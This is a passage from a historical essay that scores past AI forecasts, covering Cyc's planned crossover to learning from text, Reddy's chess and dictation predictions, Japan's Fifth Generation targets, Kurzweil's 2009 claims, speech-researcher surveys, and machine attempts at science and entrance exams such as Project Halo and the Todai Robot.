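In 1989 Lenat reported about half a million entries. He expected ten times as many by the middle of 1990 and ten times as many again by the end of 1994:

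| Date | Entries | Status in 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | About 500,000 | Reported |
| Mid-1990 | About 5 million | Expected |
| End of 1994 | About 50 million | Expected |

Lenat wrote that a "crossover" would come at "roughly that point", after which it would be cost-effective to let the system grow by learning "mostly on its own and from online texts". The project had started in September 1984 with a ten-year schedule, so his "tongue-in-cheek answer" to the question in his title was "September 1, 1994."

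The exact day matters little, but Lenat meant the schedule seriously. He wrote that the crossover had always been due ten years after the project began, and that this had not changed. He also expected his colleagues in machine learning, who didn't count hand entry as learning, to accept him as one of them again in the second half of the 1990s. The forecast has a capability and a date, and its criterion is a comparison of costs. Outsiders couldn't see Cyc's accounts, but they could find out whether the staff were still entering most of the knowledge by hand.

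In its first five years or so, the project had added about 100,000 entries a year. To go from 5 million entries to 50 million in four and a half years, it would have to add 10 million a year, a hundred times as many. Lenat did not plan to hire a hundred times as many people, so nearly all of the increase had to come from reducing the work each entry took.

### What the forecast took for granted

Lenat had some evidence that entries became easier to add as the knowledge base grew. The team insisted on defining every concept in terms of simpler ones, which was a burden at first, but over time more of the simpler concepts it needed were already there. Lenat had worried that the staff would become inconsistent, using the same term in slightly different senses or entering the same fact twice under different names, but he reported that the base was converging.

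Cheaper hand entry does not by itself bring the crossover any nearer. Let H(N) be the cost of adding a fact by hand when the base holds N entries, and R(N) the cost of getting a fact from text, including the time people spend correcting the machine's mistakes. The crossover comes when

R(N) < H(N)

If both methods take less effort as N grows, the effort of reading has to fall faster for the two to cross. Lenat's evidence concerned only H. The article reports no trial in which a larger base made reading easier, and it gives no reason for placing the crossover at 50 million entries rather than 5 million or 5 billion. The figure matches his estimate that common knowledge runs to tens of millions of items, but a program may need more or less than that before it can read.

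The forecast also relied on Cyc being able to turn ordinary sentences into formal statements once it knew enough. A sidebar in the 1985 paper shows how hard this is, using the sentence "Grebes have small wings." The team found six things it could mean. The wings might be short in absolute terms, short compared with the grebe's other parts, or short compared with the wings of other water birds, for instance. What the encyclopedia meant was a comparison of two ratios:

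(grebe's wing ÷ grebe's other parts) ÷ (typical water bird's wing ÷ its other parts)

The sentence is true in this sense if the result is well below 1. A staff member recognised the intended meaning and chose the right slot for it. Knowledge about birds would help a program make the same choice only if it could pick out the relevant facts from millions of others. Ernest Davis (2016) makes the same point about the finished system in *Evaluating CYC*. Cyc needs enough rules, but avoiding the irrelevant ones is probably harder.

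### Objections on paper

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith reviewed Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper in "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia" (1991). He complained that they went from sweeping claims about knowledge to the details of an engineering project without the theory that should connect the two, such as an account of what gives a structure inside a computer its meaning. Smith also argued that meaning depends on the circumstances in which people use words, and that a store of fixed statements leaves those circumstances out.

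By the mid-1990s Lenat's team was dealing with circumstances by placing each assertion in one or more contexts, also called microtheories. "You can usually see people's noses" holds in a context with adequate light and sighted people, while a different context covers total darkness. Cyc could also store the assertions that vampires don't exist and that Dracula is a vampire by placing them in separate contexts. This answers part of Smith's objection, but people still had to write out the assumptions behind each context, and a program that reads has to determine from the text which context applies.

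In *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*, another philosopher, Copeland, called Cyc the severest test so far of the idea that a machine can think by manipulating explicit statements. He examined how it handled old philosophical problems, including the nature of substances. Copeland argued that if every piece of gold contained some quartz and every piece of quartz some gold, Cyc's definition would make gold and quartz the same substance. We could reply that only the pure gold inside a nugget counts as a piece of gold, but then we would have to say whether a nugget with a thin layer of rock through the middle contains one piece or two.

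Lenat generally answered such worries by saying that Cyc needed to handle only the common cases. In 1989 he admitted that it couldn't easily reason about some strange sets of moments that mathematicians define, but added that most people can't either. This answer works well for everyday conversation, where people don't need to count the pieces of gold in a nugget. But when an outsider tried Cyc, it had trouble with common cases too.

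### Pratt's visit in 1994

In April 1994, five months before the date he had jokingly forecast, Lenat said in WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994) that all programs "up through today" lacked common sense. The same year, Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, questioned Cyc in a short session and wrote a report. He had prepared a long list of questions, including how much taller Tom was than Harry, given the differences in height between Tom, Dick and Harry, and whether Tom could be taller than himself. *CYC: Building HAL*, a student paper by Stoffer (2000), says Pratt never got to ask them. He concluded that he had set his expectations too high.

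Hal Finney's mailing-list post *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine* (2001) summarises what Pratt found. Cyc contained the fact that bread is food, but not that bread isn't a drink, nor that food and drink are normally different things. It had the planets' relative sizes but not their actual sizes, and it recorded that the Earth has an atmosphere but not that the sky is blue. It also contained the facts that lack of food causes hunger and that people can die of starvation, but nothing that connected hunger with starvation. Without that connection, the program presumably could not infer that lack of food can lead to death, which would explain why Pratt later told Stanford Magazine that Cyc "doesn't know that you die without food".

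These gaps show why convergence was an unreliable sign of progress. The knowledge base already contained "food", "hunger" and "starvation", so adding a fact about them would have been quick. But having more reusable concepts does not guarantee that anyone has entered the facts that connect them. It seemed to Finney that everything depended on whether someone had typed in a particular fact.

One short session is weak evidence about such a large system, and other evidence was more favourable to Cyc. In a 1998 Pentagon test, about a dozen teams each entered 300 pages of obscure data into their systems, which then answered complicated strategic questions. According to the company, Cyc scored better than all the others combined. Finney saw no conflict between this result and Pratt's findings. The test rewarded systems for combining facts their staff had just entered, and Cyc's staff had practised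 entering facts for years, whereas common sense has to cover questions nobody has prepared for.

Another member of the mailing list replied that Cyc was probably far from having most of common sense but further along than any rival, and that if Pratt wanted objective measures he could devise some. Finney answered that the important question was whether Cyc was far enough along to be useful. Pratt objected to the whole approach because he thought researchers should improve a computer's ability to reason with facts instead of giving it more of them. Lenat called this attitude "physics envy", a wish for an equation of thought short enough to print on a T-shirt, and said his way was the only way until someone found such an equation.

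### Lenat's own account in 1995

MCC's sponsors extended the original ten years of funding, due to end in 1994, by one year. In January 1995 the project moved to a new company, Cycorp, with Lenat as president. According to Whitten's FAQ, which draws on information from the project, the team still hoped Cyc would learn by reading. People might first type in facts in English, and "eventually" Cyc would read for itself and ask for help only with ambiguous passages. The team had also largely dropped the encyclopedia from its plan. Cyc's knowledge base included what a capital city is, but not necessarily that Kathmandu is the capital of Nepal.

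Lenat (1995) published a progress report, *CYC*, a year after the due date. His team had put in a person-century of work, less than the 150 person-years estimated in 1985, and had entered about a million general assertions using about 100,000 concepts. Lenat now described the original plan as writing a million axioms by hand, a "critical mass" from which automatic reading and learning would start in the mid-1990s. By that description, the team had reached the critical mass, but the project was only "moving toward the transition point". Lenat said he had very high hopes for automatic reading and learning in the next ten years. The due date had therefore moved from 1994 to some time before about 2005, and the threshold had dropped from tens of millions to one million.

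The smaller number is partly a change of units. In the frame-based system an entry was a value in a slot, so the half million entries of 1989 were probably items like "transportee: Water". An assertion in the later language can be far more general. Lenat gave the example of a thousand occupations. To state separately for each one that it is distinct from each of the others, the staff would need

1,000 × 999 = 999,000

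rules, such as "Surgeons are rarely masons." A single rule can do the same work if it says that two occupations are distinct unless one is a kind of the other. For this reason Lenat called the exact number of assertions a "red herring". He was right that a smaller base can hold more knowledge, and Finney mentions that the team had cut the base to a quarter of its size shortly before Pratt's visit by removing redundancy. But if the count means so little, then a threshold expressed as a count can't tell anyone when the machine will be ready to read.

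Lenat used Bar-Hillel's box and pen example, and a version of Winograd's sentences in which police arrest the demonstrators, to show why a reader needs common sense. Like Bar-Hillel, he held that statistics could not resolve such ambiguities, and language models later proved both men wrong. His premise that knowledge speeds up learning has held up better, as fine-tuning shows. He was wrong that people had to write the first store of knowledge by hand.

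Lenat asked how far users would get with a simpler system that lacked Cyc's everyday knowledge, and answered, "Nobody knows; the question will be settled empirically."

### Size, cost and customers after 1995

Cyc kept growing, but the published figures for its size are not directly comparable because they use different units (entries, assertions, facts and rules). Some also cover only the part of the knowledge base that Cycorp gave to outsiders.

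| Date | Size | Effort or cost so far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | About 500,000 entries | | Lenat |
| 1995 | More than 400,000 "significant assertions", fewer than 30,000 of them if-then rules | | Whitten |
| 1995 | About 1 million general assertions | 100 person-years | Lenat |
| 2002 | About 1.5 million assertions | 600 person-years, $60 million | Stanford Magazine |
| 2012 | 2,039,000 facts in OpenCyc, the free version | | Davis |
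| 2016 | 5 million facts in ResearchCyc, the version for researchers | | Davis |

Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) reports "tens of millions" of rules after 35 years. In an April 2025 essay on *Yuxi on the Wired*, Yuxi Liu puts the final totals at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or about $7 a rule. If one rule is counted as equal to one 1989 entry, Cyc took forty years to reach 60% of the size Lenat had expected in ten.

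Cycorp supported itself with contracts from the Defense Department and private companies. Around 1995 it had prototypes that searched captioned pictures in response to English queries and checked databases for impossible entries, such as employees hired before they were born. In 2016 a partner company, Lucid, was working with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Knight reported that a doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system was supposed to return the patients and the reasoning behind each choice. Such explanations are a strength of hand-written logic, but Lucid's staff had to add new medical knowledge to the knowledge base for this job, as the Cyc team had always done.

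Two years later, Lenat called Cyc "more or less done" in *Why "AI" is Only Half the Answer* (2018), slides for the Society of Petroleum Engineers. He meant that a new application now required only slight extensions to its knowledge base. By then he was recommending combining logic and statistics to reach "real AI".

Other researchers mostly ignored Cyc. Davis, who works on commonsense reasoning and wanted Cyc to get a fair hearing, wrote in 2016 that the field regarded it as "a very elaborate failure". Few people outside Cycorp used it, and they reported that it was hard to learn. Davis pointed out that Cycorp's customers must have been reasonably satisfied, since they had kept the company in business for 30 years, but nobody could tell what this implied without knowing what they used Cyc for. Liu is harsher. He finds no evidence that Cyc ever had general intelligence and says the company's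 secrecy made matters worse.

Apart from its part in Project Halo, a test on chemistry exam questions, Cycorp published little that outsiders could score. Davis explains that an evaluation would be difficult because people wrote what is in Cyc, so almost all of it is probably true and checking a sample would reveal little. How much is missing matters more, but no one has a list of all common sense to compare Cyc with. He suggested that the company show Cyc ruling out impossible readings of text, such as one in which a pronoun refers to the wrong person. In 1995, Lenat had used the sentences about the police and the demonstrators to argue for this ability.

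## Forecasts of dictation, translation and textbook reading, 1981 to 1999

In 1988 Raj Reddy, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed the whole field in his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. The published text, *Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (1988), covers three goals that involve language. Reddy expected computers to take dictation with a large vocabulary before 2000. He described a Japanese plan for a telephone that translates between callers; the first phase would take seven years and cost $120 million. He also set a long-term challenge for a machine to read a chapter of a first-year college text and answer the questions at the end.

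Only the first is a forecast that we can mark right or wrong. The seven years were the length of a research phase, and Reddy did not promise callers a working product at the end of it. The textbook challenge has a good criterion, since the book already contains the questions, but it has no date. Mani (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence’s Grand Challenges*, treats everything on Reddy's list as a task for the following thirty years, which would make the reading machine due in 2018. That is a generous way to turn a challenge into a forecast. Reddy had both a date and a calculation for one other goal, a machine that could beat the world chess champion.

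### The chess forecast

Chess players have ratings, which organisers calculate from the results of games. If a player's opponent is D points ahead, the player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

Programs that play in tournaments are rated in the same way, so their progress can be measured on the same scale as the champion's strength. The slides *Grand Challenges of AI* (Reddy, 2019) give ratings of 1950 for Northwestern University's program of the 1970s and 2250 for a Bell Labs program that reached master level. In 1988 Reddy estimated that programs were improving by about 45 points a year. At that rate, a machine would be champion by about 1998.

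The forecast implies that the best machines of 1988 were about 450 rating points behind the champion, a gap they would close in ten years at 45 points a year. The rating formula gives a player that far behind an expected score of 0.07, or seven points from a hundred games. If the gap closes, the expected score rises to one half. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a year earlier than forecast, and its designers collected the Fredkin Prize for the first program to defeat a reigning champion. When Herbert Simon forecast the same event in 1957, there were no program ratings to extrapolate from.

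The trend lasted because faster computers played better chess. A chess program searches possible moves and replies, and a faster machine can look further ahead in the time allowed. Mani lists what made Deep Blue strong, including a chip designed for chess search, many processors working in parallel and a database of grandmaster games. The first two are mainly ways to search more positions per second. Reddy could not be sure in 1988 that extra speed would keep raising ratings, and one successful forecast doesn't show that such trends are generally reliable. But he did know how much the machines had improved and how much more they needed to improve.

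Nothing comparable existed for reading. Winograd's program answered questions about toy blocks and other programs covered other small subjects, so nobody could say which read better or by how much. Researchers counted what they had put into their programs, such as words, rules or entries in a knowledge base. These counts measure effort, and they can rise for years while comprehension of unfamiliar text stays poor. Faster computers didn't help much either, because running a program faster doesn't supply a missing fact, such as that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens.

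People later disagreed about whether a machine had met the reading challenge. Reddy counted it as met in 2019, when a program answered over 90% of the questions on an eighth-grade science exam. Those were multiple-choice questions without diagrams, for pupils about five years younger than the readers of a first-year college text. Mani, who knew of the same result, saw only "moderate amounts of progress" on the wider goal that included the textbook exercise. Language models can now do the exercise as Reddy originally described it.

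### Dictation, and what Sphinx showed

Researchers could measure progress in speech recognition by playing the same recordings to different programs and counting the wrong words. Church (2003), in *Speech and language processing*, compares the field's "consistent progress over decades" with the steady improvement of computer chips. Results were already encouraging when Reddy spoke. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, describes an American defence programme of 1971 to 1976 that aimed to understand connected speech on a limited subject, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and less than 10% error. The groups it funded met the goal comfortably.

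Reddy's dictation forecast came true almost three years before its deadline. In April 1997 Dragon released NaturallySpeaking, the first commercial program that let users dictate without pausing between words, and IBM's ViaVoice followed in June. Moore (2005) calls the release a surprise in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*, so Reddy had been more optimistic than some of his colleagues.

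In the address he also said he had been surprised that Sphinx, a speech recogniser his student Kai-Fu Lee built at Carnegie Mellon, did better with probabilities learned from recordings than recognisers built from experts' knowledge. Researchers had tried, for instance, to write rules for telling one consonant from another in a picture of the sound.

Sphinx treated each word as a chain of short sounds. One set of probabilities described how a speaker moves from each part of the chain to the next, and another described what the microphone picks up at each part, which varies because people pronounce the same word differently. The program estimated both from recorded sentences whose words it had been given. Engineers call this a hidden Markov model. To recognise a new recording A, the program looked for the sequence of words W with the highest value of

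P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability of hearing this recording if the speaker said those words. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words in that order. A program can choose between two phrases that sound alike by picking the more probable one, without using any information about what either means.

Lee, Hsiao-Wuen Hon and Reddy later published accuracy figures for a task with 997 words and speakers whom the program had not heard before. They varied how tightly a grammar limited the next word:

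| Rough number of possible next words | Words recognised correctly |
|---|---|
| 997 (no grammar) | 71% |
| 60 | 94% |
| 20 | 96% |

Without a grammar, Sphinx got nearly three words in ten wrong. People dictating letters don't choose each word from only 60 options, so its 94% accuracy with the grammar didn't prove that dictation was close. The result did support the method, since researchers could improve it by collecting more recordings and text, without interviewing phoneticians again.

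Some engineers had needed less persuading than Reddy. Moore quotes Fred Jelinek, who led IBM's speech group, as saying at a 1985 workshop, "Every time we fire a phonetician/linguist, the performance of our system goes up". In the same years, Lenat was relying on people to write Cyc's knowledge by hand. The speech results were a reason to doubt his approach, but not a strong one, because recognizing someone's words requires much less knowledge than learning from what they mean.

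### What the Fifth Generation project promised

The largest language programme of the period was part of Japan's Fifth Generation project. Moto-oka (1981) presented the plan in *Fifth Generation Computer Systems* at an international conference in Tokyo, and work began in April 1982. The planners wanted computers that ordinary people could use by speaking and writing. Gaines explains this partly by economics, since factories would soon make more chips than offices and laboratories could buy, and only a mass market of untrained users could absorb the rest. Japan also had its own reason to want dictation, because written Japanese needs some 3,500 characters and no available keyboard was good enough for routine use.

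The plan had numerical targets for its language systems, which Gaines lists:

- A general translation system would have a vocabulary of 100,000 words and an accuracy of 90%. Human translators would do the remaining 10%, and the total cost would be at most 30% of the cost of human translation.
- A question-answering system would have 2,000 Japanese words and 1,000 rules of inference after five years, with the user resolving any ambiguity. It would later grow to 5,000 words and 10,000 rules.
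- A typewriter operated by speech would start with a few hundred words and reach 10,000, and it would correct its errors by analysing the meaning of the text.

These look much easier to check than "intelligent computers", but the most important number is unclear. Suppose that 90% accuracy means that the system translates nine words in ten correctly. If its errors fall at random, the chance that a sentence of twenty words contains none is

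0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

Only about one sentence in eight would then be free of errors, and an editor would have to find the mistakes in the rest. If the planners meant that nine sentences in ten would be correct, the system would be very useful. The targets for vocabulary and rules are clear but have the weakness of all such counts.

Gaines thought that none of the three language targets was very demanding for the time. He pointed out that expert systems already used up to about 2,500 rules and that a practical system translated from Spanish to English. But he called the background knowledge that Bar-Hillel had described "a major hurdle" for translation. The systems he cited succeeded mostly because their subjects were narrow, and he gave no example of one that stayed accurate after its builders widened its subject.

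John McCarthy made a better assessment in his draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). The book he was reviewing predicted substantial success for the Japanese. McCarthy had little doubt that the project could build parallel machines that run on logic, but he thought common sense needed discoveries "that cannot be scheduled in advance". When he visited the institute in Tokyo and asked who was working on common sense, he was told that nobody was. The institute had borrowed about 40 people from computer companies for three years each, and he doubted that this arrangement suited the problem.

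By 1987 the project's stated goals had narrowed. In *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, Kazuhiro Fuchi (1987), who directed the institute, told a translation conference that the project "does not directly include machine translation". He now described its work as basic technology that others might use in translation. His main evidence of progress was a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. The researchers wrote grammar rules such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase", and a converter turned each rule into a line of a logic program. An older version took 112.5 seconds to parse one English sentence of about two dozen words, and a new one took 1.75 seconds, 64 times as fast.

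The test covered only grammar, and the program found five possible structures for that sentence and six for another. A translator has to know which structure the writer meant, and greater speed could not solve that problem, which had stopped the American projects of the 1960s. Fuchi expected a knowledge base of common-sense rules to solve it, and he named Cyc as a project building one. The two best-known language programmes of the 1980s thus relied on the same unproven idea, so their failures are not fully independent evidence about AI forecasts in general.

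The project's main phase ended in 1992. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at 54.15 billion yen, about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. In June 1992 the New York Times reported that the project had missed many of its goals and that the government would give the software to anyone who wanted it. In the article, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, Fuchi says critics had first called the project too reckless and now complained "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals". The newspaper mostly blamed the computer industry's move away from specialised machines, which had seemed a wise choice in 1982. That explains why companies didn't want the hardware, but not why the language systems were missing, since they would have been valuable on any computer.

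### Kurzweil's world of 2009

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had built speech-recognition products, published dated forecasts in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Speech researchers took some of them seriously enough to include them in a survey. Every six years from 1997, a workshop on automatic speech recognition asked attendees to give the year when each statement on a list would become true, or to answer "never". *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) reports five rounds of answers alongside Kurzweil's dates.

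Two of the statements are his predictions for 2009. The first is that people would create most text by speaking to a computer, and the second is that most routine business transactions would take place between a person and a "virtual personality" with an animated face. Both were wrong. In 2009, 56% of the researchers who answered the survey said that the first would never happen. In 2021, their median date was 2050 for the first and 2070 for the second.

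Good dictation programs had existed for twelve years by 2009, so recognition accuracy can't fully explain why people kept typing. Unlike Reddy, who forecast only what a machine would be able to do, Kurzweil forecast what most people would choose to do. Many at the 1997 workshop firmly believed that dictation would soon be available on most personal computers, but they were much less sure how many people would use it. Typing is quiet and easy to correct, and it leaves a writer free to think between phrases. Routine purchases did move onto computers, as Kurzweil expected, but people generally make them by filling in a web page, without a simulated face.

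Reddy's forecast of translating telephones, which Moore and Marxer date to the 2000s, is harder to score. Mani considers it "mostly done" by 2021, since a phone app could interpret between two speakers and one such service covered 44 languages. In the same year the speech researchers' median date was 2034, probably because they had a stricter standard in mind. Mani also notes that the apps could still fail on metaphors, slang and a doctor's spoken notes. In 2019 Reddy had listed speech translation as unfinished and set a threshold of less than 5% error between any two of the top 100 languages. His 1988 goal had no such threshold, so people with different needs, such as a tourist and an interpreter, could disagree about whether it had been met.

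| Forecast | Due | Verdict | When it arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy: machine beats the chess champion | About 1998 | Right | 1997 |
| Reddy: large-vocabulary dictation | Before 2000 | Right | 1997, for continuous speech |
| Reddy: translating telephone | No date for a product | Cannot be scored | By 2021, according to Mani |
| Reddy: college chapter and its questions | No date | Cannot be scored | An easier school exam in 2019, the full exercise later |
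| Fifth Generation: translation at 90% accuracy | About 1992 | Late | By 2021, if phone apps count |
| Fifth Generation: speech typewriter | About 1992 | Late | 1997, in commercial products |
| Fifth Generation: general question answering | About 1992 | Late | 2011, if IBM's quiz program Watson counts |
| Kurzweil: translating telephones | 2000s | Late | By 2021, according to Mani |
| Kurzweil: most text created by speech | 2009 | Wrong | Not by 2021 |
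| Kurzweil: most routine business with a virtual personality | 2009 | Wrong | Not by 2021 |

### How common the optimism was

People who lead large projects or write books about the future are not a fair sample of their field. Muehlhauser concluded that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive within a few decades, because earlier failures had made them careful. The 1980s boom was mostly in expert systems, and a company could invest in these without believing that a machine would ever read a book. One such system helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for new computers, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Sales of AI products and services grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

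Researchers worried about the enthusiasm. In 1982 Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* that romantic expectations would again end in disappointment. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel, held near the height of the boom. Its moderator, Drew McDermott, spoke of "deep unease" among those who had been in the field for more than about four years, who feared that expectations were too high and that the result would be a disaster.

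Muehlhauser's finding rests on histories of AI and on how few forecasts he found from the 1970s and 1980s. Those forecasts would not include a researcher who privately expected human-level AI within twenty years. He also warns that the collection of forecasts he used may be badly biased, because its compilers searched mainly in circles they knew. Still, the histories agree, and the 1984 panel also supports his finding. The failures of Lenat and the Fifth Generation are compatible with it, because experts could be cautious about human-level intelligence but overconfident about a narrower goal such as reading, which turned out to need much of the same knowledge.

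Language researchers were often cautious about the narrower goals too. Tsujii (1986) described an ongoing dispute between researchers in language understanding, who complained that translation programs didn't understand the texts they translated, and translation researchers, who replied that understanding programs were prototypes that worked only in strongly restricted subjects and could not be extended. Both complaints were fair. By 1987 the ATR laboratory in Osaka was working on automatic telephone interpretation, probably as part of the Japanese effort that Reddy described. Myers, a researcher there, examined ten conversations to list problems that were "not yet obviously solved", and expected the list to grow.

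The best evidence for the 1990s is the first round of the speech survey, which 81 of the 180 people at a 1997 workshop completed. Asked when a caller would talk to a machine by telephone for more than ten minutes and take it for a human being, they gave a median date of 2050, and 30% answered "never". The results were so negative that the organisers, after discussing what funding agencies might think, agreed not to publish them, and they appeared only in 2005. Outsiders could therefore read Kurzweil's book in 1999 but not the survey. If other fields also withheld pessimistic forecasts, the published record makes past experts look more optimistic than they were.

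The researchers still made mistakes, in both directions. These are the median dates from three of the five rounds:

| Statement | Asked in 1997 | Asked in 2009 | Asked in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most automated telephone systems accept speech beyond digits | 2002 | 2015 | 2021 |
| Voice recognition is commonly available at home | 2007 | 2020 | 2022 |
| People normally book flights by speaking to a machine | 2007 | 2022 | 2030 |
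| Programs transcribe speech as accurately as an average person | 2020 | 2035 | 2030 |
| A caller talks to a machine for over ten minutes without realising it | 2050 | 2050 | 2030 |

In 1997 the first three seemed likely to be on sale soon, but their expected dates each slipped by fifteen years or more. One respondent that year answered every item with "in 10 years", adding that this answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would be valid for another 25. The conversation had seemed among the most distant, but its expected date moved twenty years closer. Moore and Marxer connect this change with the growing effectiveness of large language models. Only 21 people answered in 2021, so the last column is a rough guide.

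The researchers also misjudged how long their own methods would last. In 2003, 41% said most speech recognisers would never completely abandon hidden Markov models, the method Sphinx had used fifteen years earlier to show that learned probabilities could beat experts' rules. The median predicted date for abandoning them was 2040. By 2021 nobody answered "never", and the median was 2025.

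## Science and entrance exams as tests of machines, 2003 to 2019

Machine reading had no measure comparable to the chess rating until researchers began giving machines exams written for students. These exams have agreed answers, thousands of human scores for comparison, and questions that the machine's builders did not choose. They also let outsiders score projects such as Cyc. But a machine's score depends on how much of the reading people do for it, and in the first large trial people did all of it.

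### Project Halo

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, wanted a "Digital Aristotle", a program that could tutor students and help scientists in any science. His company Vulcan first set up a six-month pilot in 2002. Three teams took part: the research institute SRI International with Boeing and the University of Texas, the German company Ontoprise, and Lenat's Cycorp. Each had four months to encode 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook.

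The systems then sat an exam of 100 new questions in the style of Advanced Placement (AP) chemistry, which American high school students take for college credit. Before they did, the teams spent two weeks translating every question into formal logic, and a committee checked that the translations gave nothing away. One question gave the concentration of an acid and its pH, and asked for the constant Ka, which measures how readily the acid splits into ions. Ontoprise's system received the numbers 0.2 and 3 with labels attached. By its hand-written rules, a pH of 3 means a hydrogen ion concentration of 0.001, and so

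Ka = [H⁺] × [A⁻] ÷ [HA] = 0.001 × 0.001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.000005

The system chose the right rule and explained it in English, but a person had already worked out what the question was asking.

Three chemistry professors marked the answers. *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) reports that the systems got between 30% and 50% of the questions right. That was worth about a 3 on the five-point AP scale, close to the human average of 2.82, assuming the systems would have done as well on the rest of the syllabus as on the 70 pages. All three failed a question about the difference between the subscript 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of the formula. They contained the relevant facts but lacked a method for comparing two things.

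Cycorp's result bears on Lenat's forecast that a large store of general knowledge would make new subjects easier to add. Its knowledge base was about a hundred times the size of either rival's, but the team could not show that this had helped, and it finished slightly behind both. It lost some marks because, when its system could not prove one option right, the system tried to eliminate the others and sometimes answered with several letters, which earned nothing. The four months of work on chemistry were a fair test of whether common sense speeds up the learning of chemistry, though not of common sense itself.

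Each team spent roughly $10,000 a page, or

70 × $10,000 = $700,000

for less than a tenth of a typical thousand-page textbook.

Gunning and colleagues acknowledged that the pilot had covered only a small part of one science, and that experts in logic had encoded the knowledge and translated the questions. In the next phase, from 2004, scientists with 20 hours of training entered facts about physics, chemistry and biology by drawing diagrams of linked concepts. Other people, with four hours of training, typed questions in simplified English. Full English was still too hard for the system. About 40% of the exam questions the team analysed referred back to something already mentioned, as a pronoun does.

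The team also decided against having the program read the textbooks, because they did not expect any automatic method to capture the content precisely enough to answer AP questions. The researchers shared Lenat's faith in formal knowledge, but they made this decision ten years after the date he had given for a machine that learned from texts.

### The Todai Robot

Japan's National Institute of Informatics began a more ambitious project in 2011, to build a "robot" that could win admission to the University of Tokyo, known as Todai. The robot was a program with no body. NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013) gives two target dates. The program was to score highly on the National Center Test, a multiple-choice exam for university applicants, by 2016, and to pass the university's own exam, which requires written answers, in 2021. These targets were not quite forecasts,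 and the project's leader, the mathematician Noriko Arai, even said she aimed to find out what AI could not do, according to Kuwahara (2018), in *The Limits of AI*. But the targets had dates, and the university's pass mark gave a criterion for success.

Yusuke Miyao, one of the project's deputy directors, explained in 2013 why people would be surprised by which problems are hard for a program. If a factory builds three cars a day and has to build twelve, a child sees at once how to work out the number of days. A program with no concept of a car or a factory can't easily turn the sentence into a formula, though it can calculate integrals far more easily. Miyao also expected great trouble with photographs, graphs and comic strips.

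Japanese exam results usually come with a deviation value, which Fujitsu (2016), a partner in the project, defines in effect as

50 + 10 × (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation

An average student gets 50. In 2016 the program took a mock Center Test and scored 525 out of 950, with a deviation value of 57.1. If the scores followed a normal curve, this put it in the top quarter. The results by paper come from the National Institute of Informatics' *センター試験模試 6 科目で偏差値 50 以上* (2016), a press release:

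| Paper | Program's score | Students' average | Deviation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| World history | 77 of 100 | 44.8 | 66.3 |
| Physics | 62 of 100 | 45.8 | 59.0 |
| Mathematics IA | 70 of 100 | 54.4 | 57.8 |
| Mathematics IIB | 59 of 100 | 46.5 | 55.5 |
| Japanese history | 52 of 100 | 47.3 | 52.9 |
| English, written | 95 of 200 | 92.9 | 50.5 |
| Japanese | 96 of 200 | 96.8 | 49.7 |
| English, listening | 14 of 50 | 26.3 | 36.2 |

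People still did some of the reading for the program. In physics, they converted the questions into a form it could process. In the two mathematics papers, they corrected parts of its interpretation. Without those corrections, it would have scored 43 on each, below the student average.

The program's best result needed no such help. On a mock of the University of Tokyo's mathematics paper for science applicants, it solved four of the six problems completely and scored 80 out of 120, when students averaged 30.8. Its deviation value was 76.2, up from 44.3 a year earlier. The program translated each problem into equations and inequalities, then applied a method called quantifier elimination, which replaces a statement about some unknown number with an equivalent statement that no longer mentions it. For example, "there is a real number x such that x² + bx + c = 0" becomes

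b² − 4c ≥ 0

Fujitsu credits the improvement to better grammar and dictionaries, and to a way of converting problems with sines and cosines into a form the method could handle.

The program wrote history essays by searching textbooks and Wikipedia, picking out sentences and arranging them. Kuwahara writes that the result was better than most students' essays. The marks support this only for 2015, when the program got 9 points out of 26 on the long essay and students averaged 4.3. In 2016 it got 3 out of 20, and students averaged 4.6.

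In November 2016 the team gave up trying to pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam, as The Japan Times (2016) reported. The overall result had hardly changed in a year. Arai said AI did badly on questions that require "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". She later wrote in *子どもたちの読解力向上に向け、組織的な対策を*, an article for teachers, that AI in the near future would be helpless with problems it had not seen before, because it could give only statistical answers drawn from large amounts of data.

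The table fits her diagnosis of her program at the time. The program did well where it could look up a fact or set up an equation, and was no better than average in the two language subjects. But one year of flat scores shows only that progress with the methods then in use had slowed. When she extended her diagnosis to the near future, she assumed that statistical methods would keep failing at the same tasks.

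### The Allen AI Science Challenge

An American competition held in the same period set easier questions and gave the machines no help in reading them. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2), which Paul Allen had also founded, ran its Science Challenge from October 2015 to February 2016. The organisers' account, *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge*, reports that 780 teams took part and 170 submitted a final program. The questions were from eighth-grade science, for pupils aged about 13 or 14, and each had four options and no diagram. AI2 hid the 2,583 real test questions among more than 18,000 it had generated artificially, to prevent anyone from answering by hand.

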